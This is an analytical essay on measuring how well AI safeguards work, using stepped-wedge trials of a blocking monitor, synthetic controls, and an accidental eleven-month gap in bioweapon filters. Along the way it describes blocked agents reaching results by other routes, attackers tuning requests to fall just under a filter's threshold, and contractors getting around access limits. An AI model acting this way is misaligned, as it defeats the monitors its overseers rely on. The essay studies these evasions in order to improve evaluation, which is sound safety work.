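Suppose a developer has eight teams whose AI agents write and run code, and a new monitor that can block an agent's action before it takes effect. The developer first sets a safe floor, the safeguards that stay on for every team throughout the experiment. These could include isolation from the public internet, no access to production credentials, human approval before any code ships, and the existing after-the-fact monitoring.

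The new monitor starts in log-only mode for all eight teams. It reads every task and records what it would have blocked, but doesn't intervene. Two teams then switch to blocking at each of the four steps in the schedule above. While the monitor is only logging, if it flags something that could cause serious harm, the alert still goes to a person who can stop the agent. This makes logging and blocking more alike for the worst events, but those are too rare for the trial to measure anyway.

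Log-only operation lets staff find and fix false alarms before they disrupt anyone's work. Staff can also use the logs to predict the effect of blocking, then check that prediction against the trial. Suppose they predict that blocking would stop 60% of violations, but violations fall by only 40% in the trial. One explanation is that a third of the blocked agents reach the same result by another route.

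The outcome has to be frequent and independent of the monitor. One candidate is the share of tasks in which an agent changes files outside its assigned project, taken from access logs that the agent can't edit. Whether this predicts anything worse is a separate question about surrogates. Say it happens in 2% of tasks, and each team runs 2,000 tasks a month for five months. For this schedule, Hussey and Hughes's variance formula reduces to:

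Var(θ) = 8σ²(σ² + 5τ²) / (40σ² + 120τ²)

Here σ² is the variance due to chance in one team's monthly rate, 0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000, and τ is the standard deviation between teams, assumed to be 0.6 percentage points. The standard error is about 0.18 points. Multiplying it by 2.8 gives 0.5 points, the smallest effect the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting, which is equivalent to a fall from 2% to 1.5%.

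That is optimistic, because it assumes that the teams' underlying rates only move together. If each team's rate also drifts independently by 0.3 points from month to month, the smallest detectable fall rises to about 0.7 points, a third of the original rate. More tasks would help only a little, because they wouldn't reduce the drift. Even with unlimited tasks, the trial couldn't reliably detect a fall of less than about 0.5 points.

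The trial is far too small to detect an effect on catastrophes. Half of its 80,000 tasks run without blocking. At a catastrophe rate of 1 in a million, those 40,000 tasks would produce 0.04 catastrophes on average, and the safe floor should reduce that number further. Even a trial with equal arms would need at least six catastrophes to detect an effect. The trial also measures only what the monitor adds to the safe floor. Without the floor, the same monitor might prevent much more harm, or it might be overwhelmed.

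### Few teams, spillover and model updates

Eight teams starting two at a time can start in 2,520 orders, enough for a permutation test. Four teams starting one at a time have only 24 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is about 4%. Standard software can give misleading results when there are few groups. In Hussey and Hughes's simulations with 24 groups, two common methods found a nonexistent effect in 7–10% of trials, instead of the intended 5%, until the researchers applied a correction.

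With so few teams, a random order can also be unbalanced, and there is a 1 in 28 chance that the two riskiest teams go first. The developer can prevent this by dividing the teams into a riskier half and a safer half and drawing one team from each half at every step, which still leaves 576 possible orders.

Spillover between teams can bias the result in either direction. If agents share instructions or staff move between projects, teams that are still waiting may improve too. Suppose blocking cuts violations from 2% to 1.2% in the teams that have it, and habits that spread from those teams lower the rate to 1.6% in the others. Comparing the two groups over the same period then shows a benefit of 0.4 percentage points, half the true figure. But if staff send awkward jobs to teams without blocking, the violation rate in those teams rises and the monitor looks more effective than it is. The developer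 should therefore fix which team handles which work before the draw.

Police studies offer mixed evidence on whether the effects of training spill over to untrained officers. The Avon and Somerset trial found no sign of spillover between waves of training. Goh, a criminologist who studied de-escalation training in Camden, New Jersey, found no significant effect when comparing individual officers but a 40% fall in serious force across the department. Goh suggests that trained officers may have influenced untrained ones. If so, comparing officers within one department would miss most of the benefit.

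A mid-trial model update causes few problems if every team gets it on the same day, because the period effects account for the change. If the teams with blocking update first, the analysis can't separate the update's effect from the monitor's. Even a simultaneous update may change how well the monitor works, in which case the developer needs separate estimates for the old and new models, each based on less data. The monitor should stay fixed during the trial, but its developers can run a newer version alongside it in log-only mode and compare the two afterwards.

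Rollout schedules can easily slip, as they have in medical trials. The NIH Collaboratory's *Stepped Wedge Designs* describes a US trial that added information about normal results to spine-scan reports. A few clinics refused the text until its wording was changed. Approving the change took several months, during which those clinics departed from their random schedule. In another trial, at 25 trauma centres, regulators paused the work in its final period, when it was recruiting only patients who would receive the new care. Heagerty and Magnus also report that patients recruited later had worse symptoms, so the new care was tested on harder cases. An AI rollout would have the same problem if teams took on harder tasks as their agents improved, though adjusting for period effects would remove it if all teams did so at the same pace.

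Because of these difficulties, Heagerty and Magnus advise against the stepped-wedge design when another rigorous design is feasible. AI developers often have an alternative that hospitals lack, since software can randomly turn blocking on or off for each task. With the same 80,000 tasks split evenly, a trial randomized by task could detect a fall of about 0.3 points, compared with 0.5 for the stepped-wedge rollout. Randomizing by task works less well when agents carry memories from one task to the next, or when staff change how they work because they know that blocking is off for some tasks. In those cases, it is better to randomize by team.

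### Whether the delay is justified

Supporters of stepped-wedge trials argue that they are fairer than ordinary ones because everybody gets the measure in the end. During the Ebola outbreak, the design seemed like a way to test a vaccine without denying it to anyone. Critics replied that for someone at risk now, waiting can be the same as getting a placebo. Heagerty and Magnus also find the fairness argument weak, because if the evidence for a measure is poor, eventually giving it to everybody may spread something worse than what it replaced.

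A blocking monitor could turn out that way if false alarms lead staff to work around it, or if blocked agents switch to routes that are harder to see. Its effect is therefore uncertain enough to test in a trial, and the developer should be ready to remove the monitor if the results are bad.

How much risk the delay adds depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. If engineers can connect only two teams a month, the rollout is gradual anyway, and randomizing the order doesn't delay teams on average. If they could switch on blocking everywhere in period 2, the schedule leaves 24,000 tasks without blocking that would otherwise have had it. If the safe floor holds catastrophes to 1 in 10 million tasks and the monitor would prevent 90% of them, the delay adds about a 1 in 460 chance of a catastrophe. If the floor is much weaker than the developer believes and the rate is 1 in 100,000,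 the delay adds about 0.2 expected catastrophes. The developer can't learn from the trial which rate is closer to the truth.

The people harmed by a catastrophe may also be outsiders who know nothing of the trial. Medical researchers face a milder form of this problem. All the NIH Collaboratory trials that had used the design by 2022 received waivers of the usual consent rules. Such waivers are easier to defend when a trial adds a line of text to a scan report than when it exposes strangers to serious risk. A reasonable compromise is to give the monitor to the most dangerous projects at once, leave them out of the experiment, and randomize the order in which the rest receive it. The developer then learns least about the projects that most need the monitor, but a better estimate would not justify leaving them without it.

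## Synthetic controls: building the missing comparison from other units

A stepped-wedge rollout needs teams that are still waiting for the safeguard. When a developer has already switched on a filter for a whole product, no such teams remain, so the comparison has to come from other products, companies or regions. Usually none of these is a close match on its own. A synthetic control combines several into a weighted average, with weights chosen so that the average resembles the treated unit before the safeguard was introduced. The term is unrelated to the synthetic attacks that developers plant in a monitor's workload.

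### Choosing the weights

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, set out the standard method. They call the untreated units the donor pool. Let Yⱼₜ be the outcome for unit j in period t, and let unit 1 be the treated one. The analyst gives each donor a weight wⱼ under two rules:

wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ wⱼ = 1

Among the weights that obey these rules, the analyst picks those that bring the weighted donors closest to the treated unit before the intervention, both in the outcome and in other traits that predict it. The estimated effect in each later period is the gap that opens up:

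effectₜ = Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ

Both sums run over the donors only.

Suppose a coding assistant gets a new filter at the start of month 4, and three similar products from the same company do not. The table gives violations per 10,000 tasks:

| | Weight | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 0.5 | 40 | 38 | 42 | 44 |
| Product B | 0.3 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Product C | 0.2 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
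| Synthetic control | | 54 | 46 | 48 | 51 |
| Coding assistant | | 54 | 46 | 48 | 36 |

The weighted average matches the assistant's violation count in the first three months. In month 4 it predicts 51 violations and the assistant has 36, so the filter prevented an estimated 15, or 29%. Comparing the assistant only with its own previous month would give an estimate of 12, because that ignores the rise that would have happened without the filter. Comparing it with the plain average of the other products would give about 19, but that average did not match the assistant's count before the filter was introduced.

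With three donors, only two weights are free, because the weights must sum to one. Two free weights can often fit two months of data by luck, so only the third month tests the match. Ten donors have nine free weights, which could fit nine months perfectly by luck. Abadie (2021) warns that short records, noisy outcomes and large donor pools all make such false matches more likely. A match that lasts for years is much harder to get by luck, so it suggests that the weighted donors respond as the treated unit does, even to unmeasured influences. Difference-in-differences is less flexible, because it assumes that the effect of unmeasured differences between units stays constant over time.

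The rules on the weights keep the synthetic control within the range of the donors. If the assistant had started with 90 violations in month 1, more than any donor, no weighted average could have matched it. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the fit is poor. A good fit can also mislead if the donors are very unlike the treated unit. The Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool* lists similar donors and a roughly linear relationship between traits and outcome among the method's conditions. A blend of a children's tutor and a hacking tool might match a general chatbot's violation rate for a while, but there is little reason to expect the match to last.

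### California's tobacco programme

Abadie and colleagues demonstrated the method on Proposition 99, which took effect in California in January 1989. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack, paid for anti-smoking campaigns and prompted many local smoking bans. Californians already smoked less than other Americans, and their smoking had begun to fall earlier, so the rest of the country was a poor comparison.

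The researchers had 19 years of sales data from before the programme. They removed states that had started large tobacco programmes or raised cigarette taxes sharply during the study, which left 38 donors. Only five received any weight: Utah (0.334), Nevada (0.234), Montana (0.199), Colorado (0.164) and Connecticut (0.069). In 1988, cigarette sales per person were 90.1 packs in California, 91.6 in the synthetic California and 114.2 on average across all 38 donors.

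After 1988 the two lines separated. Over the next 12 years, actual sales averaged almost 20 packs per person a year, or about 25%, lower than in the synthetic California, and by 2000 the gap was about 26 packs. Abadie and colleagues estimated an effect of 24 packs by 1997, while an earlier study that compared California with the rest of the United States estimated about 14. They attribute part of the difference to the earlier study's inclusion of states such as Massachusetts and Florida, which passed similar laws and so made California's programme look less effective than it was.

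### Placebo tests

The gap could still be due to chance. To check, the analyst pretends that each donor in turn had the intervention, builds a synthetic control for it from the other units, and measures its gap. If many donors show gaps as large as California's, the method is picking up ordinary fluctuations.

Some states are hard to match even before the intervention. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales of any donor in every year before 1989, so no average of other states could reproduce them. Abadie and colleagues therefore divided each state's mean squared error after 1988 by its error before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states. If r₁ is the treated unit's ratio and J is the number of donors, the p-value is:

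p = (number of units with a ratio of at least r₁) / (J + 1)

The count always includes the treated unit, so with J donors p can never be smaller than 1/(J + 1). For California that is 1/39, or 0.026. With five comparable AI developers as donors, p could be no smaller than 1/6, or about 0.17, however well the safeguard worked. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 donors, and there are not 19 other developers at the frontier.

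This p-value comes from an ordinary randomisation test only if the unit that got the intervention was chosen at random. California chose its own programme, so 0.026 measures how unusual its gap was among the states and is weaker evidence than the same p-value from a randomised trial.

An analyst with few donors can also test the method by pretending the intervention happened earlier than it did. Abadie describes a study of German reunification in which a mix of Austria, the United States, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands stood in for West Germany. When the researchers moved the reunification date to 1980, the synthetic country still tracked the real one until about 1990, when a gap appeared. Leaving out each of the five countries in turn did not change the main conclusion. Such checks are easy to run and can expose a bad match, but they don't remove the limit that having few donors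 places on the p-value.

### Police operations against drug markets

Police researchers adopted the method because a city's worst drug market has no close match to compare it with. Saunders, Lundberg and colleagues (2014), in *A Synthetic Control Approach to Evaluating Place-Based Crime Interventions*, used it to evaluate a police operation in High Point, North Carolina. In five neighbourhoods between 2004 and 2010, police built cases against street dealers, prosecuted the violent ones, and called the others to meetings that combined offers of help with a credible threat of arrest.

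Each neighbourhood had 24 to 36 blocks. Its synthetic control combined 43 to 68 blocks from elsewhere in the city, weighted to match two years of monthly crime and arrest figures and the make-up of the population. In the year after the operation, calls to the police were 16% lower than in the synthetic controls and violent crime was 34% lower, while total crime and drug crime did not differ significantly. Over the whole follow-up period, drug crime was 54% lower and total crime 28% lower, but the fall in violent crime was no longer significant. Only two of the 20 separate first-year comparisons were significant, though 16 showed less crime than in the synthetic controls.

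In the first neighbourhood, West End, most of the estimated benefit comes from a rise in calls in the comparison blocks, which is a reason for caution. Calls in West End fell 10%, from 1,788 to 1,609, while calls in its synthetic control rose 50%, from 1,788 to 2,682. West End might have had the same rise without the operation. But if some dealers moved to the comparison blocks, the operation caused part of the rise there, and the estimate counts that harm as a benefit. Saunders and colleagues looked for displacement to the city's other drug markets and found little or no evidence of it, but the synthetic control also included many blocks outside those markets. Between 9% and 33% of the blocks in each synthetic control also belonged to another target area, so police intervened there too at some point.

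A larger city offers more donors. Robbins and Davenport (2021), in *microsynth*, a guide to software for this kind of analysis, use data from a similar operation in 39 blocks of Seattle's International District, with 9,603 other blocks as possible donors. The treated blocks had 242 crimes in the first quarter of the data, when a typical set of 39 blocks had about 55. The weighted donors nevertheless matched them exactly on nine population measures and on four crime counts in each of 12 quarters. These are the results for the following year:

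| | Treated blocks | Synthetic control | Difference | p (placebo groups) | p (jackknife) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felonies | 46 | 68 | −33% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Misdemeanours | 45 | 72 | −37% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Drug offences | 20 | 24 | −16% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| All crime | 788 | 986 | −20% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

For the placebo test, the software drew 250 random groups of 39 blocks, which makes very small p-values possible. The jackknife, which measures uncertainty by repeating the analysis with some of the blocks left out each time, gave a less favourable result. One weakness of the placebo test is that the blocks in each group are scattered across Seattle instead of forming a neighbourhood. Crime in adjacent blocks tends to rise and fall together, so real neighbourhoods probably fluctuate more than random groups do, and comparing them with random groups makes ordinary fluctuations look too rare.

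Slides from NISS (2019), a US statistics institute, describe another way to handle a shortage of donors. A police evaluation had only 16 untreated districts, so the analysts made extra placebo districts by resampling the police beats inside each real one. They estimated 34% fewer shootings in one treated district, with a p-value of 0.000. Without the resampling, the p-value could not have been below 1/17, or about 0.06. Altered copies of 16 districts do not show how a seventeenth would have behaved, so the p-value of 0.000 probably overstates the evidence.

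Uneven weights also reduce the information in a comparison. If a few blocks carry most of the weight, hundreds of donors may provide only as much information as a handful. *A Framework for Synthetic Control Methods With High-Dimensional, Micro-Level Data* allowed for this in a study of Roanoke, Virginia. It concluded that a similar operation reduced crime there, but with less statistical significance than cruder methods would have given. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a research centre's summary of a related study, classes the Roanoke design as "rigorous".

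Even a convincing estimate from one place may not hold elsewhere. Saunders, Robbins and Ober (2017), in *Moving From Efficacy to Effectiveness*, followed seven sites whose staff had trained in the High Point approach. Three never carried it out, and only one of the other four reduced crime, by 28% overall. That site had kept closest to the original approach. Similarly, a filter that works in one company's product could fail in another's if the second company sets it up differently or has different users.

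### AI developers as donors

For catastrophes, the method fails at the first step, choosing the weights. If every developer has recorded zero catastrophes, any set of weights gives a synthetic control with zero catastrophes, which fits the treated developer perfectly. Abadie notes that a perfect fit can be a sign that infinitely many sets of weights would do equally well. With zero catastrophes in both the treated developer and its synthetic control, the estimated effect is zero whether the safeguard is excellent or useless. The placebo test also fails, because it divides by the error before the intervention, which is zero.

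A single catastrophe among the donors would not show how well the safeguard works, because the estimate would depend on how the donors are weighted. Suppose one of five donors has a catastrophe in the year after the treated developer adopts its safeguard, and the treated developer has none. The safeguard appears to have prevented 0.2 catastrophes if the donors are weighted equally, one if all the weight is on the donor that had the catastrophe, and none if that donor has no weight. The past record gives no reason to prefer any of these weightings.

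More frequent incidents would remove that problem, but comparing whole companies would still be difficult. If a new monitor seems to work, competitors may copy it within months, and the analyst must then drop them from the comparison, as Abadie and colleagues dropped the states with tobacco programmes. Attackers can also switch to another company's product. Suppose a filter drives 30 attempts a month away from one product and 10 of them turn up in the synthetic control. The estimated reduction will be 40, although attempts across all products fell by only 20.

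Frequent model changes shorten the usable record. California had 19 years of stable data, but a developer that releases a new model every few months has perhaps a dozen weeks before the product changes. Comparison-unit weights that fitted the old model may not fit the new one. Starting the record earlier gives more periods to match, but those periods describe a system that no longer exists.

Companies may also define events differently. If one company always counts twice as many events as another, this does little harm because the weights can adjust for a constant difference. A change in definition partway through is worse. Suppose product A in the example above began to count more kinds of event in month 4 and reported 64 violations instead of 44. The synthetic control would rise from 51 to 61, and the filter would appear to prevent 25 violations instead of 15. The analyst could not detect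 this error from the earlier months' data.

### Products, customers and regions

The method works better for frequent events inside one company. A developer can apply the same definition of a violation everywhere, update the model everywhere on the same day, and compare dozens of regions, products or business customers. In *Evaluating Generative AI Through Quasi-Experimental Design*, Chowdhury gives the example of a social media platform that introduces an AI moderator in some regions first because it lacks the computing capacity for all of them. Evaluators record policy violations, complaints and response times in all regions before and after the introduction, then compare the changes. Chowdhury suggests matching regions on size and past enforcement, which a synthetic control does more systematically.

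Suppose a developer serves 40 regions and introduces a filter in one of them, while the existing safeguards stay on in all 40. The smallest possible p-value is 1/40, or 0.025. If the region has about 400 violations a week, its count varies by about 5% by chance. A synthetic control made of four equally weighted regions of the same size varies by about 2.5%, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 5.6%. An effect would have to be about 11% to be distinguishable from chance in a single week, or about 3% on average over 12 weeks. The real threshold would be higher, since regions also diverge for reasons other than chance.

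Managers can bias the result by choosing where to start, as they can with the order of a stepped-wedge rollout. A region that has just had its worst month would probably improve even without a filter. Business customers who switch on an optional filter are probably more careful than those who don't, and may tighten their other rules at the same time. If the developer picks the region at random, the placebo test becomes a true randomisation test. Randomising the order for all 40 regions would be stronger still.

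A company evaluating its own safeguard can publish the weights before it switches the filter on, because they depend only on data from before the intervention. Abadie compares this to registering the analysis plan of a clinical trial. Publishing the weights early would stop the company from trying different donors until one set gave a flattering result, though the company would still control how it counted violations.

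### External control groups in drug trials

Medical researchers sometimes use "synthetic control arm" differently, to mean a comparison group of patients from earlier trials or hospital records. "External control group" is the clearer name. When a disease is rare or deadly, a trial may give every participant the new drug and compare them with such a group. The researchers select or weight individual patients so that the two groups have similar ages, disease stages and earlier treatments.

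Analysts who study whole regions can check whether their comparison matches the region's outcomes in the years before the intervention. Drug researchers usually can't do this when the outcome is survival, because individual patients have no death rate from before treatment to compare. They have to assume that the measured traits capture everything important, and that doctors in both settings diagnosed and recorded the disease in the same way.

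The AI equivalent would be to compare a protected model's attack success rate with published rates for other companies' unprotected models. This would require models of similar ability, equally skilled attackers and the same standard for what counts as a harmful answer. Published results rarely meet all three conditions, so a contained test of one model with and without its filter is still the better way to measure the filter's effect.

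### Trends and thresholds within one system

If there are no usable donors, an analyst can compare a system with its own past. An interrupted time series fits a trend to the period before the safeguard, extends the line and measures how far the later results depart from it:

Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ

T is the date of the change, and Dₜ is 0 before T and 1 from T onward. The line starts at a and rises by b per period. The safeguard immediately shifts the level by c and changes the slope by d. According to Abadie and colleagues, earlier studies of California's programme also compared smoking with an extension of the state's own trend.

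The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. In the coding assistant's first three months, violations fell by an average of 3 a month, so a straight line predicts about 43 for month 4. The filter then appears to have prevented about 7 violations, half the synthetic control's estimate, because the line doesn't account for the rise in the other products. Three months is far too short for a real analysis, but a longer record would not have predicted a sudden rise either. For AI products, the assumption that nothing else changed is often the weaker one, because companies tend to release a new filter together with a new model.

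Another way to estimate a filter's effect is to compare users just above and just below its blocking threshold. Suppose a filter scores each request's risk from 0 to 1 and blocks those scoring 0.80 or higher. Requests scoring 0.79 and 0.81 should be nearly alike, except that the filter blocks only those scoring 0.81. If 6% of users just below the threshold commit a confirmed violation within a week, compared with 2% of those just above it, blocking prevents violations by about 4 in 100 such users. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity, and Chowdhury lists it among the methods for settings where randomisation isn't feasible. Using it removes no protection, because the operator had already decided to let the lower-scoring requests through.

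The comparison is fair only if other influences on harm change smoothly around the threshold and users cannot control which side they land on. The second condition is reasonable for ordinary users, who never see their scores. It fails for attackers who adjust their requests until one gets through, because their successful requests cluster just below the threshold and make that side more dangerous. An unusually large number of requests there would be a warning sign. The result also applies only near the threshold. A request that scores 0.99 may come from a much more determined person, and the filter blocks all such requests, so the logs contain no similar requests that got through for comparison.

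## What accidental gaps in safeguards reveal

Sometimes a safeguard stops working without anyone having decided to remove it, which gives the operator a record of an unsafe condition that nobody could have justified creating on purpose. Researchers call this a natural experiment, in which an event outside their control changes who gets a treatment, for reasons that have little to do with the outcome. If a software error disabled a filter for a random tenth of requests, comparing them with the rest would be nearly as good as a randomised trial. The comparison would be almost worthless if an attacker had disabled the filter, because the unprotected requests would be the attacker's own.

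### Eleven months without the biology filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a large accidental gap in safeguards. In May 2025, the company began deploying models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

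A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so Anthropic could look for misuse afterwards only in the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from everyone else. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-team transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

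In Anthropic's own judgement, the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can ask for an outside review of these reports but had not done so.

### What zero cases rules out

By the rule of three, zero cases in 133 million exchanges gives an upper bound of about 2 in 100 million per exchange. Zero cases among 50,000 people gives a much looser bound of 6 in 100,000 per person. The per-person bound is more useful because exchanges are not independent. The average contractor had about 2,660 of them, and someone planning a weapon would probably ask many related questions while most people would ask none. A rate of 6 in 100,000 would mean three such people among the contractors, but 6,000 in a public service with 100 million users.

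Both bounds assume that the scan missed nothing. AI-run searches of this size do miss things, as when Anthropic (2026) initially overlooked one of its four cyber-evaluation incidents.

Anthropic could use the red-team transcripts to check the scan, because the red-teamers were deliberately asking for dangerous material. If they made 400 serious attempts to get biological help, the scan's recall was about 95%, since it flagged 378 transcripts. If they made 2,000, recall was about 19%. To calculate recall, Anthropic would need a count of those attempts that does not depend on the scan.

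A real attacker could also have used red-teaming as cover. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-team transcripts. They found no real misuse in those 30, but at 95% confidence, there could still be up to about 34 cases among the 378. Reading the other 348 would take a few days at most and remove most of that doubt.

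The result also depends on what counts as misuse. Suppose the ambiguous conversations came from five people, and a stricter reviewer judged that all five had misused the system. The upper bound would rise from 6 to about 21 in 100,000. Reviewers should write down their definition before reading the transcripts, and ideally should not know which transcripts came from a period without filters.

### What the gap says about the filter

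A count of misuse without the filter needs to be compared with a count of misuse with it. Every contractor lost the filter at once, so no group on the same platforms still had it during that period. The nearest substitute is contractor traffic after April 2026, when the classifiers were running. Anthropic could run the same scan over that traffic and compare the two periods, although the models and the contractors' tasks will have changed too.

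It could also run the classifiers over the old transcripts and count what they would have blocked. With no clear misuse in the record, the count would be almost no help in estimating how many attacks the classifiers stop, but it would be a very good measure of false alarms. If the classifiers would have blocked 13,300 of the 133 million exchanges, nearly all of those blocks would have been mistakes, a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000.

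The gap also removed less protection than it seems to have. Anthropic had not noticed that the filters were off, so it could not have told the contractors. Most of them presumably assumed that the usual protections applied, so any deterrent effect remained. In the earlier chain from attempt to harm, the expected harm during the gap was therefore λ₁h, with some attempts still deterred, rather than the unsafe counterfactual λ₀h. Evaluators can't measure the difference from a silent failure. The setting also left the models' safety training in place, so they could still refuse dangerous requests.

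### Contractors and the public

Even a perfect scan of contractor traffic would be weak evidence of what the public would do. Vendors hired the contractors to do set tasks, knew who they were and could stop paying them. Someone who wants to build a weapon would have to get the job first and then seek help through an employer's system. Members of the public choose their own questions and can often hide their identity.

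The vendors' screening explains little of the good result. Many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about, who are individuals or small groups with limited resources. In that respect the contractors were closer to the public than a company's own staff would have been. But weak screening only matters if somebody dangerous applies, and a determined attacker had no reason to think contract work offered an unfiltered model.

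In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had broken the rules by gaining access to models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, this included access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and, after reviewing the logs, judged the risk to be low. This episode is much less useful as a natural experiment because the people without filters were those who had chosen to get around the access limits.

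Evidence from ordinary use points to a higher rate of attempts. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that overlaps with the gap. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. People with that training and interest are rare, so a sample of 50,000 contractors might well contain none.

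### The revised February rating

The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The report listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as one of the protections. But about 50,000 people were exempt by accident, and Anthropic had vetted none of them itself. Anthropic had also not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk in that assessment.

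In August, Anthropic raised its February rating to low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also connects this change to the disclosure of the gap. I think Anthropic was right to raise the rating even though it found no misuse, because a risk rating describes what could have happened given the protections in place, and those were weaker than the company had believed. Finding no misuse lowers the estimate of how many attackers were present, but the filter was still missing.

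Anthropic also inferred that other, similar problems unknown to it were now more likely. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this the right thing to worry about most, because such mistakes often last so long and affect so much traffic. A simple formula shows why duration matters:

average number of open gaps = new gaps per year × average duration in years

If one gap like this appears each year and lasts eleven months, an average of 0.9 gaps are open at any time. A single known case is far too little to estimate either the rate or the duration, and the calculation omits gaps that nobody has found. But a developer that took eleven months to notice one gap should not assume that it has none now.

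Other failures in the August report support the inference. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed. Anthropic found the problem while investigating a model's odd behaviour, not through an alarm on the filters.

Known gaps are also a biased sample of all gaps, because a gap is usually found quickly if it causes visible harm but may never be found if it is harmless. Companies can also choose which accidents to disclose, which adds further bias. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but outsiders can infer very little from this about whether rivals have had similar failures.

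### Open models as a comparison

Openly released models seem to offer a much larger untreated group. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without the developer's filters. If such models rarely contribute to serious harm, filters on closed models might prevent little of it.

The main difficulty is that people run open models on their own machines, so nobody has the logs, and analysts don't know how many users there are or what they ask. Analysts can only study harm that becomes public and that investigators can trace to a model. If investigators had traced no biological catastrophe to an open model in two years, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 1.5 catastrophes a year, which is too high to be reassuring. Two years may also be too short for a slow project to finish.

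Open and closed models differ in other ways that affect harm. If the open model is less capable, the absence of observed harm from it is weak evidence of what a stronger model would do without filters. Its users also differ, since people who want to avoid filters have a reason to choose it, though many others choose it for privacy or cost. Open models are not always unprotected either, because many have had safety training, although users can often remove it.

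Filters on closed models can even cause some of the misuse of open ones. Suppose 100 people try to get dangerous help from a closed model, and each would have a 1% chance of causing serious harm with it. A filter stops 90 of them. Thirty give up, and 60 switch to an open model that gives them a 0.7% chance:

| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harms through the closed model | 1.00 | 0.10 |
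| Expected harms through the open model | 0 | 0.42 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The filter prevents 0.48 harms, although the closed model's record alone suggests 0.90, because people who leave for the unfiltered model still cause 0.42 harms there. Comparing the two models after the switch would be even more misleading, because it would count the 0.42 harms that the filter displaced as evidence of how dangerous a model is without a filter.

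Anthropic's February report distinguishes marginal risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If an equally capable open model is available, one company's filter might reduce marginal risk very little. The same filter could still reduce risk a great deal if other developers adopted it too.

A fairer comparison would use one open model that several companies host, some with a filter and some without. This removes differences in capability, but users can still choose the host that suits them. If one host adds a filter on a known date, analysts can track its violations before and after, using the other hosts as donors for a synthetic control, provided few users move between hosts.

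### Records for the next accident

Anthropic could learn from the contractor gap only because it still had the raw transcripts. The most important change is to separate logging from blocking. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an unsigned engineering essay, recommends that logs keep running whenever someone disables a filter, and that a separate service record each task and its configuration before the task starts. If the classifier had kept running in log-only mode, Anthropic would have known on the first day what the filter was failing to block.

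The essay also suggests testing filters regularly with planted attacks. Suppose a developer sends one a day along each route to its models, and a working filter catches 95% of them. It would miss both attacks in only one of every 400 pairs, so staff could take two misses in a row as a sign that the filter is missing and find the gap in two days. If one gap opened each year, the average number open at any time would fall from 0.9 to about 0.005.

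Daily tests cover only the routes that somebody has thought of, and the February report had missed the contractor platforms. Comparing request counts can reveal routes that nobody listed. If the servers running the models record every request they answer, and the classifiers record every request they check, the two totals should match. During the gap, they would have differed by about 400,000 exchanges a day.

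To estimate an effect as well as find the fault, a developer also needs to know who was unprotected and why. The records should link exchanges to a pseudonymous person, so that analysts can calculate per-person rates, and should give the exact start and end of each change in protection. They should also state what users had been told about the filters, since this determines whether the filters could still deter misuse. Red-teamers should register their exercises in advance, so that nobody can later pass off real misuse as a test. The developer should keep comparable protected traffic for at least as long as a gap might go unnoticed, which, judging by this case, is a year or more.

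Anthropic aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development activity and has AI analyse them. Such logs are sensitive, so access to them should be limited. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Once staff discover a gap, leaving it open is no longer an accident, so they should close it immediately, even if another month of data would make the estimate more precise.

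## How policing research rates its evaluations

Policing also has accidental gaps in protection, when officers go on strike. During the Montreal strike of 1969, the city had about 50 times as many bank robberies as average and 14 times as many commercial burglaries. Police forces almost never withdraw protection on purpose to measure its effect, so most evaluations compare places with and without a new programme, or one place before and after it. But crime also changes with the season, the economy and the drug trade, and police often start new programmes where crime is worst. Researchers have therefore developed schemes to grade how well a study separates a programme's effect from other influences on crime.

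### The Kansas City patrol experiment

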